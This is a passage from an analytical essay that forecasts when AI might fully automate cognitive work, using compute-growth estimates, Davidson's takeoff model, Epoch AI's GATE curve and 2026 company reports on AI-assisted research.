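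Customers are already short of chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for AI output is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce it with a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold. The demand figure is very uncertain because it relies on rough proxies, such as the volume of text that Google processes. But prices also suggest a shortage. The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI* reported in spring 2026 that the rental price of an H100, a chip from 2022, had risen by around 30 per cent since November. The three big makers of the fast memory that AI chips need had already sold most of their 2026 supply. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026, and Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reported that TSMC's customers were still asking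 for more.

So far the squeeze has not clearly slowed the supply of new computing power. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has dropped below its recent rate of about 2.5-fold a year, but the change isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Longer training runs have also contributed to growth, but they may soon stop doing so. Epoch AI found that the length of frontier runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, partly because a rival who starts later can use better chips and algorithms. On the current trend, runs will reach that limit around 2027, with a 90 percent interval from 2025 to 2029. Without longer runs, fivefold growth a year would fall to about 3.6-fold, unless developers made up the difference with more chips.

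Power looks less likely to be a limit before 2030. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* expects the largest runs of 2030 to need between 4 and 16 gigawatts and judges that efforts to expand supply are enough for runs of about 10 gigawatts. Companies can build a gigawatt-scale site in about two years, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* found that the record power capacity of a single site had doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

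Opinions about data differ more. Epoch AI expects good human-written text to become scarce but thinks developers can replace much of it with images, video and AI-generated text, including the reasoning that models produce as they practise on problems. *Slowdown After 2028* is more pessimistic and expects natural text to run out around 2029, just as funding can no longer sustain the pace. It estimates that, unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then, repeating this decade's growth in pretraining compute would take until about 2050.

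Of the two slowdown dates in the table, 2028 seems the better guess. At about that time, training runs reach their maximum length and the share of the chip supply that is easiest to obtain, and funding becomes hard to find soon afterwards. The case for 2030 is that developers' spending has so far grown faster than the 2025 estimate assumed.

### How far growth might fall

A slowdown in computing power could also slow the improvement of algorithms, since researchers use large amounts of compute to test their ideas. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what would follow if experiments were the only thing limiting progress in algorithms. After a transition of some months,

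growth rate of algorithms = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of experimental compute,

where λ stands for how much extra experiments help and β for how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If the growth of compute halves, the growth of algorithmic efficiency halves too.

The following table assumes a gap of four orders of magnitude. The starting point is fourfold growth in training compute, with algorithms tripling in efficiency. The 2.5-fold growth rate is the rate for newly sold chips, and 1.5-fold is roughly the rate when a developer's budget stays flat and only the chips improve.

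| Growth of training compute | Algorithms still triple each year | Algorithms slow in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times a year | 1.08 OOMs a year, 3.7 years | 1.08 OOMs a year, 3.7 years |
| 2.5 times a year | 0.88 OOMs a year, 4.6 years | 0.71 OOMs a year, 5.6 years |
| 1.5 times a year | 0.65 OOMs a year, 6.1 years | 0.32 OOMs a year, 13 years |

A rate of 0.5 OOMs a year therefore means nearly flat spending, which is what the slow columns in the earlier tables assume. If growth in developers' compute only slows to the growth rate of the chip supply, a rate between 0.7 and 0.9 is more reasonable, and a 20 percent point in 2030 would lead to full automation around 2035.

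Whitfill and colleagues applied their equation to time horizons, the length of tasks that AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the tasks take people. They used OpenAI's spending forecasts from 2025, under which the growth of its compute slows from about 2028. AI that can do month-long software tasks half the time then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that can do them 80 percent of the time arrives seven years later than on the old trend. The delay is longer for the 80 percent milestone because more of the progress towards it happens after the slowdown. A late 20 percent point delays full automation so much for the same reason.

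The evidence for the equation is limited. Whitfill and colleagues tested one of its consequences on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in both, but the increase slowed somewhat at the highest compute levels, and they don't regard the test as decisive. The equation also leaves out researchers, whether human or AI. If extra researchers can find better algorithms without many more experiments, algorithmic progress would slow by less than assumed in the last column.

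### What it costs to misplace the point

A forecaster who judges that the systems of 2025 had reached 20 percent could be wrong by a factor of ten or more in compute. If the true threshold takes ten times as much effective compute as they had, and the gap above it is still four OOMs, every later date is delayed by the time compute takes to grow tenfold. That is about 11 months at twelvefold annual growth, two years at 0.5 OOMs a year and two and a half years at 2.5-fold annual growth. An error of three OOMs would delay them by less than three years at the fastest rate and seven and a half at the slowest.

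Once the 2025 systems serve as the 20 percent point, the formula uses only their date, the gap and the growth rate, so the forecaster doesn't need to know how many effective FLOP they represent. Disputes over base years and algorithmic progress still affect the growth rate, but they affect the starting point only if the forecaster compares those systems with a fixed number of effective FLOP.

Davidson's original mark for 20 percent automation, 1e32 effective FLOP, is such a case. It is five orders of magnitude above the early-2025 update's figure for o1, about 1e27 effective FLOP in late 2024. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, developers would close that gap in 4.6 years and reach the mark in mid-2029, or up to 11 months sooner if the mark is measured in 2020 algorithms. In the online model's default run, they reach it in 2036. So faster growth alone makes the 20 percent point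 about seven years earlier, even for someone who thinks the AI of 2025 could automate very little.

Another four OOMs at the same rate give full automation in early 2033, four and a half years later than if the 20 percent point were at the start of 2025. But if growth drops to 0.5 OOMs a year in 2028, developers don't reach 1e32 until 2031, and full automation comes in 2039. With the same slowdown, a 20 percent point at the start of 2025 gives full automation in mid-2029. A gap of about six years between the 20 percent points then leads to a gap of about ten years between the dates for full automation.

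## If 20 percent came early, does full automation need less compute, or is the gap wider?

Someone who thinks that o1, at about 1e27 effective FLOP, could already automate 20 percent of cognitive work must believe that Davidson's figure for that point, 1e32, was five OOMs too high. What happens to the figure for full automation, 1e36, is a separate decision. If the gap stays at four OOMs, full automation needs only 1e31 effective FLOP. If full automation still needs 1e36, the gap is nine OOMs. With the 20 percent point at the start of 2025, the date formula gives:

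| What stays fixed | Requirement | Gap | At 1.08 OOMs a year | At 1.08, then 0.5 from 2028 | At 0.5 OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gap | 1e31 | 4 OOMs | late 2028 | mid-2029 | 2033 |
| The requirement | 1e36 | 9 OOMs | 2033 | mid-2039 | 2043 |

In the second row, the current level of automation doesn't affect the date. Developers have to get from 1e27 to 1e36 whether AI at 1e27 could do 20 percent of the work or 2 percent, so someone who thinks AI is still far from 20 percent also arrives at 2033. (In the full simulation, a wider gap does bring the date forward somewhat, because AI starts helping with research sooner.) So an early 20 percent point leads to a much earlier date only if it is a sign that full automation needs less compute than Davidson thought.

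### How Davidson linked the two numbers

Davidson had the opposite problem in 2023. Some of the model's random runs paired a requirement with a gap that implied AI could already automate more than 1 percent of the economy's tasks, which Davidson did not believe. Davidson redrew the other inputs until the runs no longer implied this, but kept the requirement fixed, reasoning that Cotra had already accounted for the weakness of existing AI when estimating it. This lowered the median gap from 4 OOMs to 3.3. Under the same procedure, evidence that current AI can do a great deal would widen the gap without changing the requirement.

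Another part of Davidson's work supports the opposite conclusion. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives a best guess of two to three OOMs for the gap if full automation needs 1e30 effective FLOP, and five to six if it needs 1e38 or more. A requirement of 1e30 with a three-OOM gap puts the 20 percent point at 1e27, while a requirement of 1e38 puts it at 1e32 or above. Someone who used these guesses to infer the requirement from a 20 percent point of 1e27 would therefore lower it to about 1e30, and at 1.08 OOMs a year full automation would come in late 2027. But that inference is valid only if they already thought a requirement that low was reasonably likely.

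Davidson also did a second set of random runs with a low compute requirement, a median of about 1e31. The median date for full automation was 2033.7, ten years earlier than in the main set, and one run in ten reached full automation by 2027. The median time from 20 percent to full automation fell from 2.9 years to 1.7. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson estimated that if the requirement was that low, this step had about a 40 percent chance of taking under a year and about a 70 percent chance of taking under three. These runs used the slow growth rates of 2023, so anyone who accepts the faster growth measured since would expect earlier dates.

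### The evidence for a gap of one to eight OOMs

The roboticist Hans Moravec compared AI's progress to water rising over a landscape, in which the low ground is work that machines find easy and the peaks are work they find hard. The gap is how much further the water has to rise, in OOMs of effective compute, after it has covered a fifth of the land. The *Takeoff speeds report* pieces together an estimate from several kinds of indirect evidence and gives each a weight from 1 to 5:

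| Evidence | Suggested gap | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Differences in difficulty between kinds of task | more than 3 OOMs, probably 5, possibly 8 | 4 |
| Progress within one kind of task | more than 4 OOMs, probably 5 | 3 |
| Brain size and ability across animals | probably 3 OOMs, possibly 1 | 2 |
| Brain size and ability among humans | probably 2 to 3 OOMs, possibly 0.5 | 3 |
| Length of the tasks used in training | more than 5 OOMs | 2 |
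| Difficulty of automating part of a job | smaller than otherwise | 4 |

The gap also can't be larger than the distance from existing AI to full automation, and the 20 percent point must lie above any system that clearly falls short of it. Davidson thought a training run of 1e27 effective FLOP would fall short, so with a full-automation requirement of 1e36, the gap had to be under nine OOMs. If the requirement stays fixed and 20 percent automation is placed at 1e27, the gap is exactly nine OOMs, which is right at that limit.

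**Differences between tasks.** The researcher Lukas Finnveden extrapolated the scores of OpenAI's GPT models on a range of language tests. In his extrapolation, the models pass 90 percent on the first test with about four orders of magnitude (OOMs) less training compute than on the last. The *Takeoff speeds report* lowers this gap to three OOMs because training has become more efficient, then adds two because paid work varies far more than language tests do. It also compares AlphaStar, which learned to play the video game StarCraft II by reinforcement learning, with GPT-1, a language model of similar size. AlphaStar took about 2e23 FLOP to train, and GPT-1 took 1e19. If some jobs need the first kind of training and others only the second, that alone makes a difference of four OOMs.

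**Progress within one kind of task.** GPT-3 took about 100 times as much compute as GPT-2, and better algorithms added perhaps another factor of three, for a total of 2.5 OOMs. Davidson guessed that going from 20 percent of language work to all of it would take two more improvements of that size, or about five OOMs, which better training might reduce to four. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* also suggests that this gap is wider than the one between GPT-3 and GPT-4, which is about two OOMs. In the board game Go, by contrast, one to three OOMs of training compute covered the range from an intermediate amateur to the world's best player.

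Studies of people suggest that a brain 10 percent larger goes with about 4.5 more IQ points. A tenfold increase is about 24 steps of 10 percent, or roughly 110 points, which is the gap between an IQ of 45 and one of 155. If a model ten times as large needs 100 times as much training compute, covering that range takes two OOMs. Davidson calls this extrapolation heroic, and it ignores how uneven AI's abilities are. For example, a pocket calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which someone with an IQ of 45 can't do.

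Suppose that work consists of 100 tasks, that every job uses 90 of them, and that an employer can't use AI in a job until AI can do 80 of those 90. If AI masters the tasks one by one, almost no jobs become automatable for a long time, and then nearly all do at about the same time. The more closely real work resembles this example, the smaller the gap between 20 percent and full automation.

Some skills might need training in which the model acts for weeks before anyone can tell whether it did well. If AI can learn 20 percent of tasks from ten-second exercises but needs month-long ones for the rest, the difference in length alone is about five orders of magnitude. Davidson gave task length little weight because the concept is disputed.

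In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an outside reviewer thought that Davidson had combined these badly. Progress within one field is the wrong sort of evidence, the reviewer argued, since AI had overtaken people in some fields before it could do anything useful in others. Brain sizes give only a lower limit, because AI has to do tasks that are hard for machines as well as those that are hard for people. When several lower limits differ, a forecaster should take the largest instead of averaging them. The penalty for reinforcement learning might also add to the differences among language tasks, for a total above eight OOMs. The reviewer concluded that four OOMs was probably too low, but allowed that a new trick like "chain of thought" might bring full automation within a few years.

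### How that evidence looks in 2026

If AI could readily do 20 percent of cognitive work in early 2025, the gap to full automation must be wider than the half or one OOM that the brain comparisons allow, because the largest training runs have probably grown by about two OOMs since then and AI is still well short of doing all cognitive work. The early date also weakens the argument about parts of jobs. If AI could already do a fifth of the work while so far from doing all of it, automating work piece by piece can't be as hard as the example with 100 tasks implies.

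Chain of thought is now standard in leading models, but full automation did not immediately follow. Still, the compute estimates based on task length and AlphaStar look too high, because they assume that a model must learn long or game-like tasks from scratch. Models now learn most of what they know in pretraining, which gives feedback at every word, before they start reinforcement learning.

The test-score evidence has a different problem. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three tests of economically valuable digital work for Epoch AI and concluded that the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for high scores to mean that AI could take over whole digital professions. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) makes a similar criticism of GDPval, OpenAI's test of realistic job tasks, even though hundreds of experts helped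 build it. If the tests leave out the hardest parts of jobs, the distance between the first and last test that AI passes understates the gap between 20 percent and full automation. The omission could also lead people to date the 20 percent point too early.

Researchers at MIT are collecting broader data. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) distinguish between AI that suddenly masters small groups of tasks and AI that improves gradually at most tasks together, and they have workers judge AI output on more than 3,000 job tasks. But knowing which pattern holds doesn't settle how wide the gap is between 20 percent and full automation, because AI that improves at most tasks together can still take a long time to master the hardest ones.

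On balance, the evidence now favours a gap somewhat above four orders of magnitude for people who accept the early date, since that date rules out the low estimates. There is little support for a gap of nine.

### The curve between zero and full automation

The Full Takeoff Model also needs to know how much compute AI needs for every other share of tasks. Its code works this out from the requirement and the gap alone. Let u be the seventh root of the gap, so that u is about 3.7 for a gap of 10,000. The code then places six points and draws straight lines between them on a logarithmic scale:

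| Share of tasks | Formula | Default | Gap fixed at 4 OOMs | Requirement fixed at 1e36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | requirement ÷ u^10.5 | 1e30 | 1e25 | 3e22 |
| 5 percent | requirement ÷ u^9.5 | 4e30 | 4e25 | 6e23 |
| 10 percent | requirement ÷ u^8.5 | 1.4e31 | 1.4e26 | 1.2e25 |
| 20 percent | requirement ÷ u^7 | 1e32 | 1e27 | 1e27 |
| 50 percent | requirement ÷ u^4 | 5e33 | 5e28 | 7e30 |
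| 100 percent | requirement | 1e36 | 1e31 | 1e36 |

The range from zero to 20 percent automation is always half as long as the gap, so it spans two OOMs when the gap is four and 4.5 when the gap is nine. A wider gap therefore also lengthens the early part of the curve, which means that smaller systems count as automating some work.

### Testing the curve on GPT-3 and GPT-4

This makes it possible to check a claim about 2025 against older models. GPT-4 took about 2.1e25 FLOP. OpenAI trained it in 2022, so the figure needs no conversion to 2022 algorithms. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion tokens, which gives 3.2e23 FLOP by the usual formula. The curve implies these shares:

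| Assumption | GPT-3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent at 1e26 physical FLOP, gap of 4 OOMs | 0 percent | 12 percent |
| 20 percent at 1e27 effective FLOP, gap of 4 OOMs | 0 percent | 3 percent |
| 20 percent at 1e27 effective FLOP, gap of 9 OOMs | up to 4 percent | 11 percent |

The first row uses 1e26 FLOP as the 20 percent point without converting it to effective compute. GPT-4 is then less than one OOM below that point and should have been able to automate about an eighth of cognitive work when it came out in March 2023. At $0.5 trillion a year for each percent, that work is worth roughly $6 trillion a year. An eighth is about twelve times the 1 percent that Davidson took from market figures as an upper limit, and slow adoption is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

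Counting better algorithms moves GPT-4 further from the 20 percent point and lowers its share to about 3 percent, but that result is sensitive to the conversion. If GPT-4's algorithms were already twice as efficient as the base year's, its share would be just over 5 percent.

The nine-OOM gap again fits past models poorly. GPT-3's figure is the weaker evidence against it, because GPT-3 used 2020 algorithms. If those were a ninth as efficient as 2022 algorithms, GPT-3's share drops from 4 percent to almost nothing, but GPT-4's stays at 11 percent. Someone who keeps the requirement at 1e36, places 20 percent at 1e27 and accepts the model's curve has to believe that AI could already do a tenth of all cognitive work in early 2023.

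The calculation also works in reverse. Suppose a forecaster puts 20 percent at 1e27 effective FLOP at the start of 2025 and has a view on the most that GPT-4 could have automated. The curve then sets an upper limit on the gap:

| GPT-4 could automate at most | Largest gap | Largest requirement | Latest date at 1.08 OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 3.6 OOMs | 4e30 | spring 2028 |
| 5 percent | 4.7 OOMs | 5e31 | spring 2029 |
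| 10 percent | 7.8 OOMs | 7e34 | spring 2032 |

The model gives an earlier date for full automation if GPT-4 could do less, because a rise from 1 percent to 20 percent within two years is steep, and the model extends that steep rise. The gap can be wider and the date later if the 20 percent point represents more effective compute. If algorithms triple in efficiency each year, 1e26 physical FLOP in early 2025 equals 2.7e27 effective FLOP. With the 20 percent point there and GPT-4 at 5 percent at most, the gap could be as wide as 5.9 OOMs and full automation could come as late as mid-2030.

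### Whether the early part of the curve can predict the rest

All of these limits depend on the link between the two parts of the curve, and one critic of the model found that this link produces strange results. If the requirement for full automation rises from 1e36 to 1e39 and the gap widens from four OOMs to seven, the 20 percent point stays at 1e32 and only the hardest tasks become harder. Yet the model then reaches 6 percent automation, the point at which investors pour in money, about two and a half years sooner. This can happen even when 20 percent automation also becomes harder.

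There might be good reasons to change one end without the other. A forecaster could decide, for example, that the last tasks need large amounts of reinforcement learning while language models alone can handle the first fifth. The critic therefore wrote an alternative curve that fixes the early points relative to the 20 percent point:

- 0 percent at 0.01 × the 20 percent point
- 5 percent at 0.037 × the 20 percent point
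- 10 percent at 0.139 × the 20 percent point
- 50 percent at 0.00508 × the requirement + 0.99492 × the 20 percent point

With a gap of four orders of magnitude, the curve is almost the same as the original. With the harder final tasks, the date of 6 percent automation no longer moves, and going from 20 percent to full automation takes 11 years instead of 8.6.

The critic also tried the opposite change, in which 20 percent automation is as hard as before but a single technique then automates the rest, so the gap almost disappears. In the original model, this delays 6 percent automation by three years and brings full automation forward by only a little over one year. With the alternative curve, the date of 6 percent automation doesn't change and full automation comes 3.4 years sooner.

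On the alternative curve, GPT-4's share is about 3 percent whether the gap is four OOMs or nine, so the test no longer rules anything out. With a nine-OOM gap, AI would reach 50 percent only at about 5e33 effective FLOP, 6.7 OOMs beyond the 20 percent point. At 1.08 OOMs a year, going from 20 to 50 percent would take more than six years.

Davidson replied to the critic that if tasks are bunched together above 20 percent, they are probably bunched together below it too. That seems right as a tendency, since the same unevenness in AI's abilities affects both ranges, but a tendency is a much weaker claim than the fixed ratio in the code. The ratio also doesn't match Davidson's stated view that going from 1 to 20 percent takes at least roughly as much extra compute as going from 20 to 100. With 20 percent at 1e27 and four orders of magnitude (OOMs) on either side, 1 percent would fall at 1e23,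 below GPT-3. GPT-4 would then be at about 6 percent if the share grew by a constant factor with each OOM, and at 12 percent if it grew by a constant amount. So the test on GPT-4 makes a nine-OOM gap less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### How Epoch AI's later model draws the curve

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a simulation of how AI automation might affect the economy, uses a simpler curve with three inputs: the share of tasks automated at the start, the compute needed for all tasks, and a threshold between them. Up to the threshold the share stays flat. Above it,

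share = starting share + (1 − starting share) × (OOMs above the threshold ÷ OOMs from the threshold to the requirement).

By default, the starting share is 10 percent and the requirement is 1e36.5. The largest run at the start of 2025 counts as 5e25, which is 10.8 OOMs below the requirement. The sloping part covers the last 55 percent of that distance, or 5.9 OOMs, so it begins at about 4e30. AI reaches 20 percent at about 1.7e31, 5.3 OOMs short of full automation.

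That is weak independent support for a gap above four, because *GATE* bases the 55 percent partly on predictions that AI could automate a substantial amount of work within about ten years, a period in which it expected five OOMs of growth. The gap therefore comes partly from forecasts of dates, so it can't do much to check one. The requirement is also a problem, because it comes from Cotra's estimates, which assume 2020 algorithms, whereas *GATE* measures effective compute in 2025 algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year from 2020 to 2025, the same number represents about 240 times as much effective compute in *GATE* as in Cotra's estimates.

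GATE's starting 10 percent also means something different from 10 percent on the Full Takeoff Model's curve. Epoch AI derived it from spending on computing as a share of world output and from a study of automation between 1987 and 2017, so it mostly reflects older technology. Every model from GPT-3 to o1 sits on the flat part of GATE's curve, so the test on past models can't be applied. Users can raise the starting share to 20 percent, the maximum allowed. But with the other defaults unchanged, AI would then automate no further tasks until the largest run had grown by 4.9 OOMs, which takes until mid-2029 at 1.08 OOMs a year. Full automation would come in 2035. The compute requirement for full automation is fixed in this case, so a forecaster can't infer anything about its date from reaching 20 percent early.

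An optional setting in *GATE* lets investors consider several possible curves that are identical up to some level of automation, after which all but one flatten out before reaching 100 percent. Investors learn which curve is true only as automation proceeds. A forecaster in 2026 is in much the same position, because data on the first fifth of tasks fit many different curves for the rest.

### Dividing the five orders of magnitude

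Nobody has to choose between the two extremes. The 20 percent point equals the requirement minus the gap, in OOMs, and both were guesses. When it turns out five OOMs lower than expected, the more uncertain guess should move further. If both uncertainties are roughly bell-shaped and independent,

fall in the requirement = 5 OOMs × a² ÷ (a² + b²),

where a is the width of the plausible range for the requirement and b the width for the gap. *GATE* allows requirements from 1e33 to 1e41, a width of eight OOMs, and Davidson allowed gaps from one to eight, a width of seven. The requirement then falls by 2.8 OOMs, to about 1.5e33, and the gap widens by 2.2, to 6.2. At 1.08 OOMs a year, full automation comes in the second half of 2030.

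Davidson also assumed that high compute requirements for full automation tend to go with wide gaps. A correlation of 0.5 between the two reduces the new gap to 5.8 OOMs and moves the date to mid-2030. On the Full Takeoff Model's curve, a gap of 6.2 OOMs implies that GPT-4 could automate about 8 percent of tasks. Someone who trusts the curve but thinks 8 percent is too high would reduce the gap to 4.7 OOMs, which moves the date to spring 2029.

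People who accept the early 20 percent point can therefore reasonably put the gap at about five to six OOMs, which means full automation needs between 1e32 and 1e33 effective FLOP. They should expect it between mid-2029 and mid-2030 if growth holds at 1.08 OOMs a year, or between mid-2031 and mid-2033 if growth drops to 0.5 OOMs a year at the start of 2028.

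## How much does partly automated AI research shorten the remaining time?

The dates calculated so far assume that AI does not help with its own development. In practice, AI companies use their models to write code, run experiments and prepare training data. If this makes algorithms improve faster, effective compute grows faster, the next models can do more of the research, and growth speeds up again. Similar feedback loops arise when AI helps design chips and when it raises the economy's output, which leaves companies with more to spend on training.

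Davidson's simulation follows these loops in steps, each time calculating the effective compute of the largest training run and looking up what share of tasks AI can automate at that level. It then adds AI's work to human researchers' work and uses the total to update algorithms, chips and spending for the next step. The effect on the full-automation date depends mainly on how much extra research a given share of automation produces.

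### The boost from automating part of the work

Davidson applies the same reasoning to research as to the economy's output. If AI takes over a share x of research tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, which raises output by a factor of at least 1/(1 − x). The boost is larger if AI does far more of its own tasks than people did, for example by testing a thousand versions of an idea instead of ten. With an unlimited number of AI copies, the boost reaches

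largest boost = 1/(1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ),

where ρ is a negative number that describes how badly a shortage of one kind of work holds up the rest. Davidson's best guess of −0.5 makes the exponent 3. With a stricter bottleneck, such as ρ = −1, the exponent drops to 2.

| Share of tasks automated | Low estimate, 1/(1 − x) | High estimate, 1/(1 − x)³ |
|---|---|---|
| 6 percent | 1.06 times | 1.20 times |
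| 20 percent | 1.25 times | 1.95 times |
| 40 percent | 1.7 times | 4.6 times |
| 50 percent | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75 percent | 4 times | 64 times |

The very large gains come only when people have few tasks left.

### From eight years to three

Davidson made four estimates of the time from 20 percent to full automation, starting from a gap of four OOMs:

| Calculation | Years |
|---|---|
| Simple calculation, human investment only | 8 |
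| Full Takeoff Model, human investment only | 12 |
| Full Takeoff Model with AI automation | 5 |
| Median of the random runs | 3 |

The second estimate is longer than the first because the full model includes obstacles that the simple calculation leaves out. One is the delay between designing a better chip and producing it, since factories may need new equipment. Adding AI's help then makes the crossing about 2.5 times as fast. The random runs lower the estimate further, from five years to three. Their median gap is smaller, at 3.3 OOMs, which takes off a year, and they allow for the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than other work, which takes off another. The strength of the feedback has little to do with this last drop.

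A rough calculation shows how a factor of 2.5 could arise. Suppose the automated share rises evenly from 20 to 100 percent as effective compute crosses the gap, and growth speeds up by the low estimate, 1/(1 − x), where x is the automated share. The time spent on each stretch is proportional to 1 − x, which falls from 0.8 to zero and averages 0.4. The crossing therefore takes 0.4 times as long as it would without the speedup, so 12 years become about five. Three quarters of that time is spent getting from 20 to 60 percent.

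Davidson's simulation has the same pattern. In the median of his random runs, the doubling time for algorithmic efficiency falls from 2.9 years a decade before full automation to 2.4 years with five years left, 1.2 years with two years left, and 0.2 years with one year left. Someone watching AI research at 20 or 30 percent automation would therefore see only a modest speed-up, even if the feedback later became very strong.

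### The investment surge

In Davidson's model, investment also grows faster once AI passes the 6 percent mark at which investors take notice. From then on, the share of the world's AI chips used for the largest training run triples each year until it reaches a limit, and world spending on AI chips doubles about every three years. Labour and equipment for chip research grow by 17 percent a year instead of 4, and labour for algorithm research grows by 25 percent instead of 20. Developers also assign a growing share of computing power, up to about a fifth, to AI that improves algorithms.

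Judging by current spending on chips and data centres, much of this surge has already happened. A growth rate measured in 2024 or 2025 therefore includes part of it, and a forecaster who uses that rate and then adds the surge would count that part twice. A forecaster who uses the slow rates of the 2023 model and puts the 6 percent point in the 2030s has probably left the surge out.

The surge and the research feedback together explain why, for a fixed requirement, a wider gap brings full automation sooner. If full automation requires 1e36 effective FLOP, a gap of four OOMs puts the 20 percent point at 1e32, while a gap of six puts it at 1e30. With the wider gap, investors and AI researchers get useful AI two OOMs earlier, which speeds up the remaining progress. Crossing the wider gap takes longer, but it starts early enough to finish sooner. Davidson estimates that help from AI systems short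 of full automation makes full automation arrive about six years earlier than in Cotra's forecast, which left out that help.

### What the feedback implies for a 20 percent point in 2025

Applying Davidson's factor of 2.5 to the faster growth rates of the 2020s would be a mistake. If AI reached 20 percent automation at the start of 2025, and the remaining gap is four OOMs, growth of 1.08 OOMs a year would cross it in 3.7 years without AI's help. Dividing by 2.5 gives a year and a half, which would put full automation in mid-2026, a date that has already passed.

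Much of today's growth comes from buying more chips, which AI researchers can't directly speed up. A milder version applies the boost only to algorithms:

growth in OOMs per year = 0.60 + 0.48 ÷ (1 − x),

where 0.60 stands for fourfold growth in physical compute and 0.48 for a tripling of algorithmic efficiency. If x again rises evenly from 20 to 100 percent over the gap, full automation comes at the start of 2027 with a gap of four OOMs, in mid-2027 with five and in early 2028 with six. The first of these is hard to believe in December 2026. Even with six OOMs, AI should by now be able to do about 57 percent of research tasks, and algorithms should be improving 2.3 times as fast as they would without it. AI companies have published enough about their own research to check whether anything like that is happening.

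### What AI companies reported in 2026

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, gives the most detailed figures. Claude, the company's AI model, wrote more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase in May, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI, though Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

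The gains are largest when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the program run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved a speed-up of about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic still sees large gaps in Claude's ability to choose which problems are worth working on, although there are signs of progress. Anthropic picked 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked its models for a better next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. Because the test only included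 moments when the researcher had gone wrong, it doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than researchers in general.

In July Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, asked what eight times as much code implies for uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies a researcher's total output. If AI helps only with code, the simplest version of the calculation is

uplift = (increase in code)^(share of time once spent coding).

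Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding. An eightfold increase then gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.8.

That formula assumes a particular relation between code and other research work, but the estimated uplift barely changes under other assumptions. If code is of little use without more of everything else, researchers would spend less time coding, so AI must have made each hour of coding more than eight times as productive to account for the increase. In Kwa's example, each hour is 23 times as productive and the uplift is 2.75. If code can replace much of the other work, researchers would code for most of the day, so each hour would need to be only about five times as productive, and the uplift would be 2.9. Kwa also tried a version in which AI speeds up unimportant code much more than important code, which lowers the uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7. Kwa's central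 estimate is about 2.5.

All these versions assume that a line of code is as valuable as it used to be, apart from the split between important and unimportant code, and that researchers divide their time sensibly. Either assumption could be wrong. In a METR experiment from early 2025, ten developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI, with a range from 1.2 to 2.6. If the same is true at Anthropic, the real increase in code is 4.4 times and the uplift is close to two. AI also makes it easy to write programs that hardly matter, such as a tool that draws a diagram of a project's tasks. Nate Rush, who commented on Kwa's draft, thought that wordier code and low-value code together might reduce the real increase to about 2.5 times, which would be an uplift of 1.6 under Kwa's simplest formula.

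Kwa replies that wordiness can't explain most of the recent rise. Code per person was already 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, when AI was writing most of it, and rose to 5.8 and then 8 times the old level over the next two quarters. The estimate may also be too low, because it counts only help with code. An uplift between 1.6 and 2.8 seems fair.

The pace of AI progress rises by less than researchers' output, because research also needs computing power. Kwa uses a formula proposed by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

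speed of research = (researchers' output)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45.

With compute unchanged, an uplift of 2.8 makes research about 1.8 times as fast, and one of 1.6 makes it 1.3 times as fast. Doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5. This may explain why Anthropic reported large gains for its engineers but said in April that AI's effect on its overall pace was "well short of" a doubling.

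Google DeepMind has reported even less acceleration. In October, the safety report for one of its newest models, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some parts of it. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), AI writes over 75 percent of the lab's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still need repeated guidance or contributions from people. AI therefore writes a similar share of the code at the two companies, and that share is a poor guide to how much AI speeds up research.

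In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, nevertheless called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Both statements can be true, because new ideas become harder to find as a field advances, so a lab might need more and more help from AI just to keep its old pace. But The News International reports no measurement behind Kavukcuoglu's remark, so the October finding deserves more weight.

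Evidence from outside the companies also suggests that AI is still well short of doing the whole job. Owen (2026) answers no in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, based on early results from a test called InnovationEval. But the evidence could soon change. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

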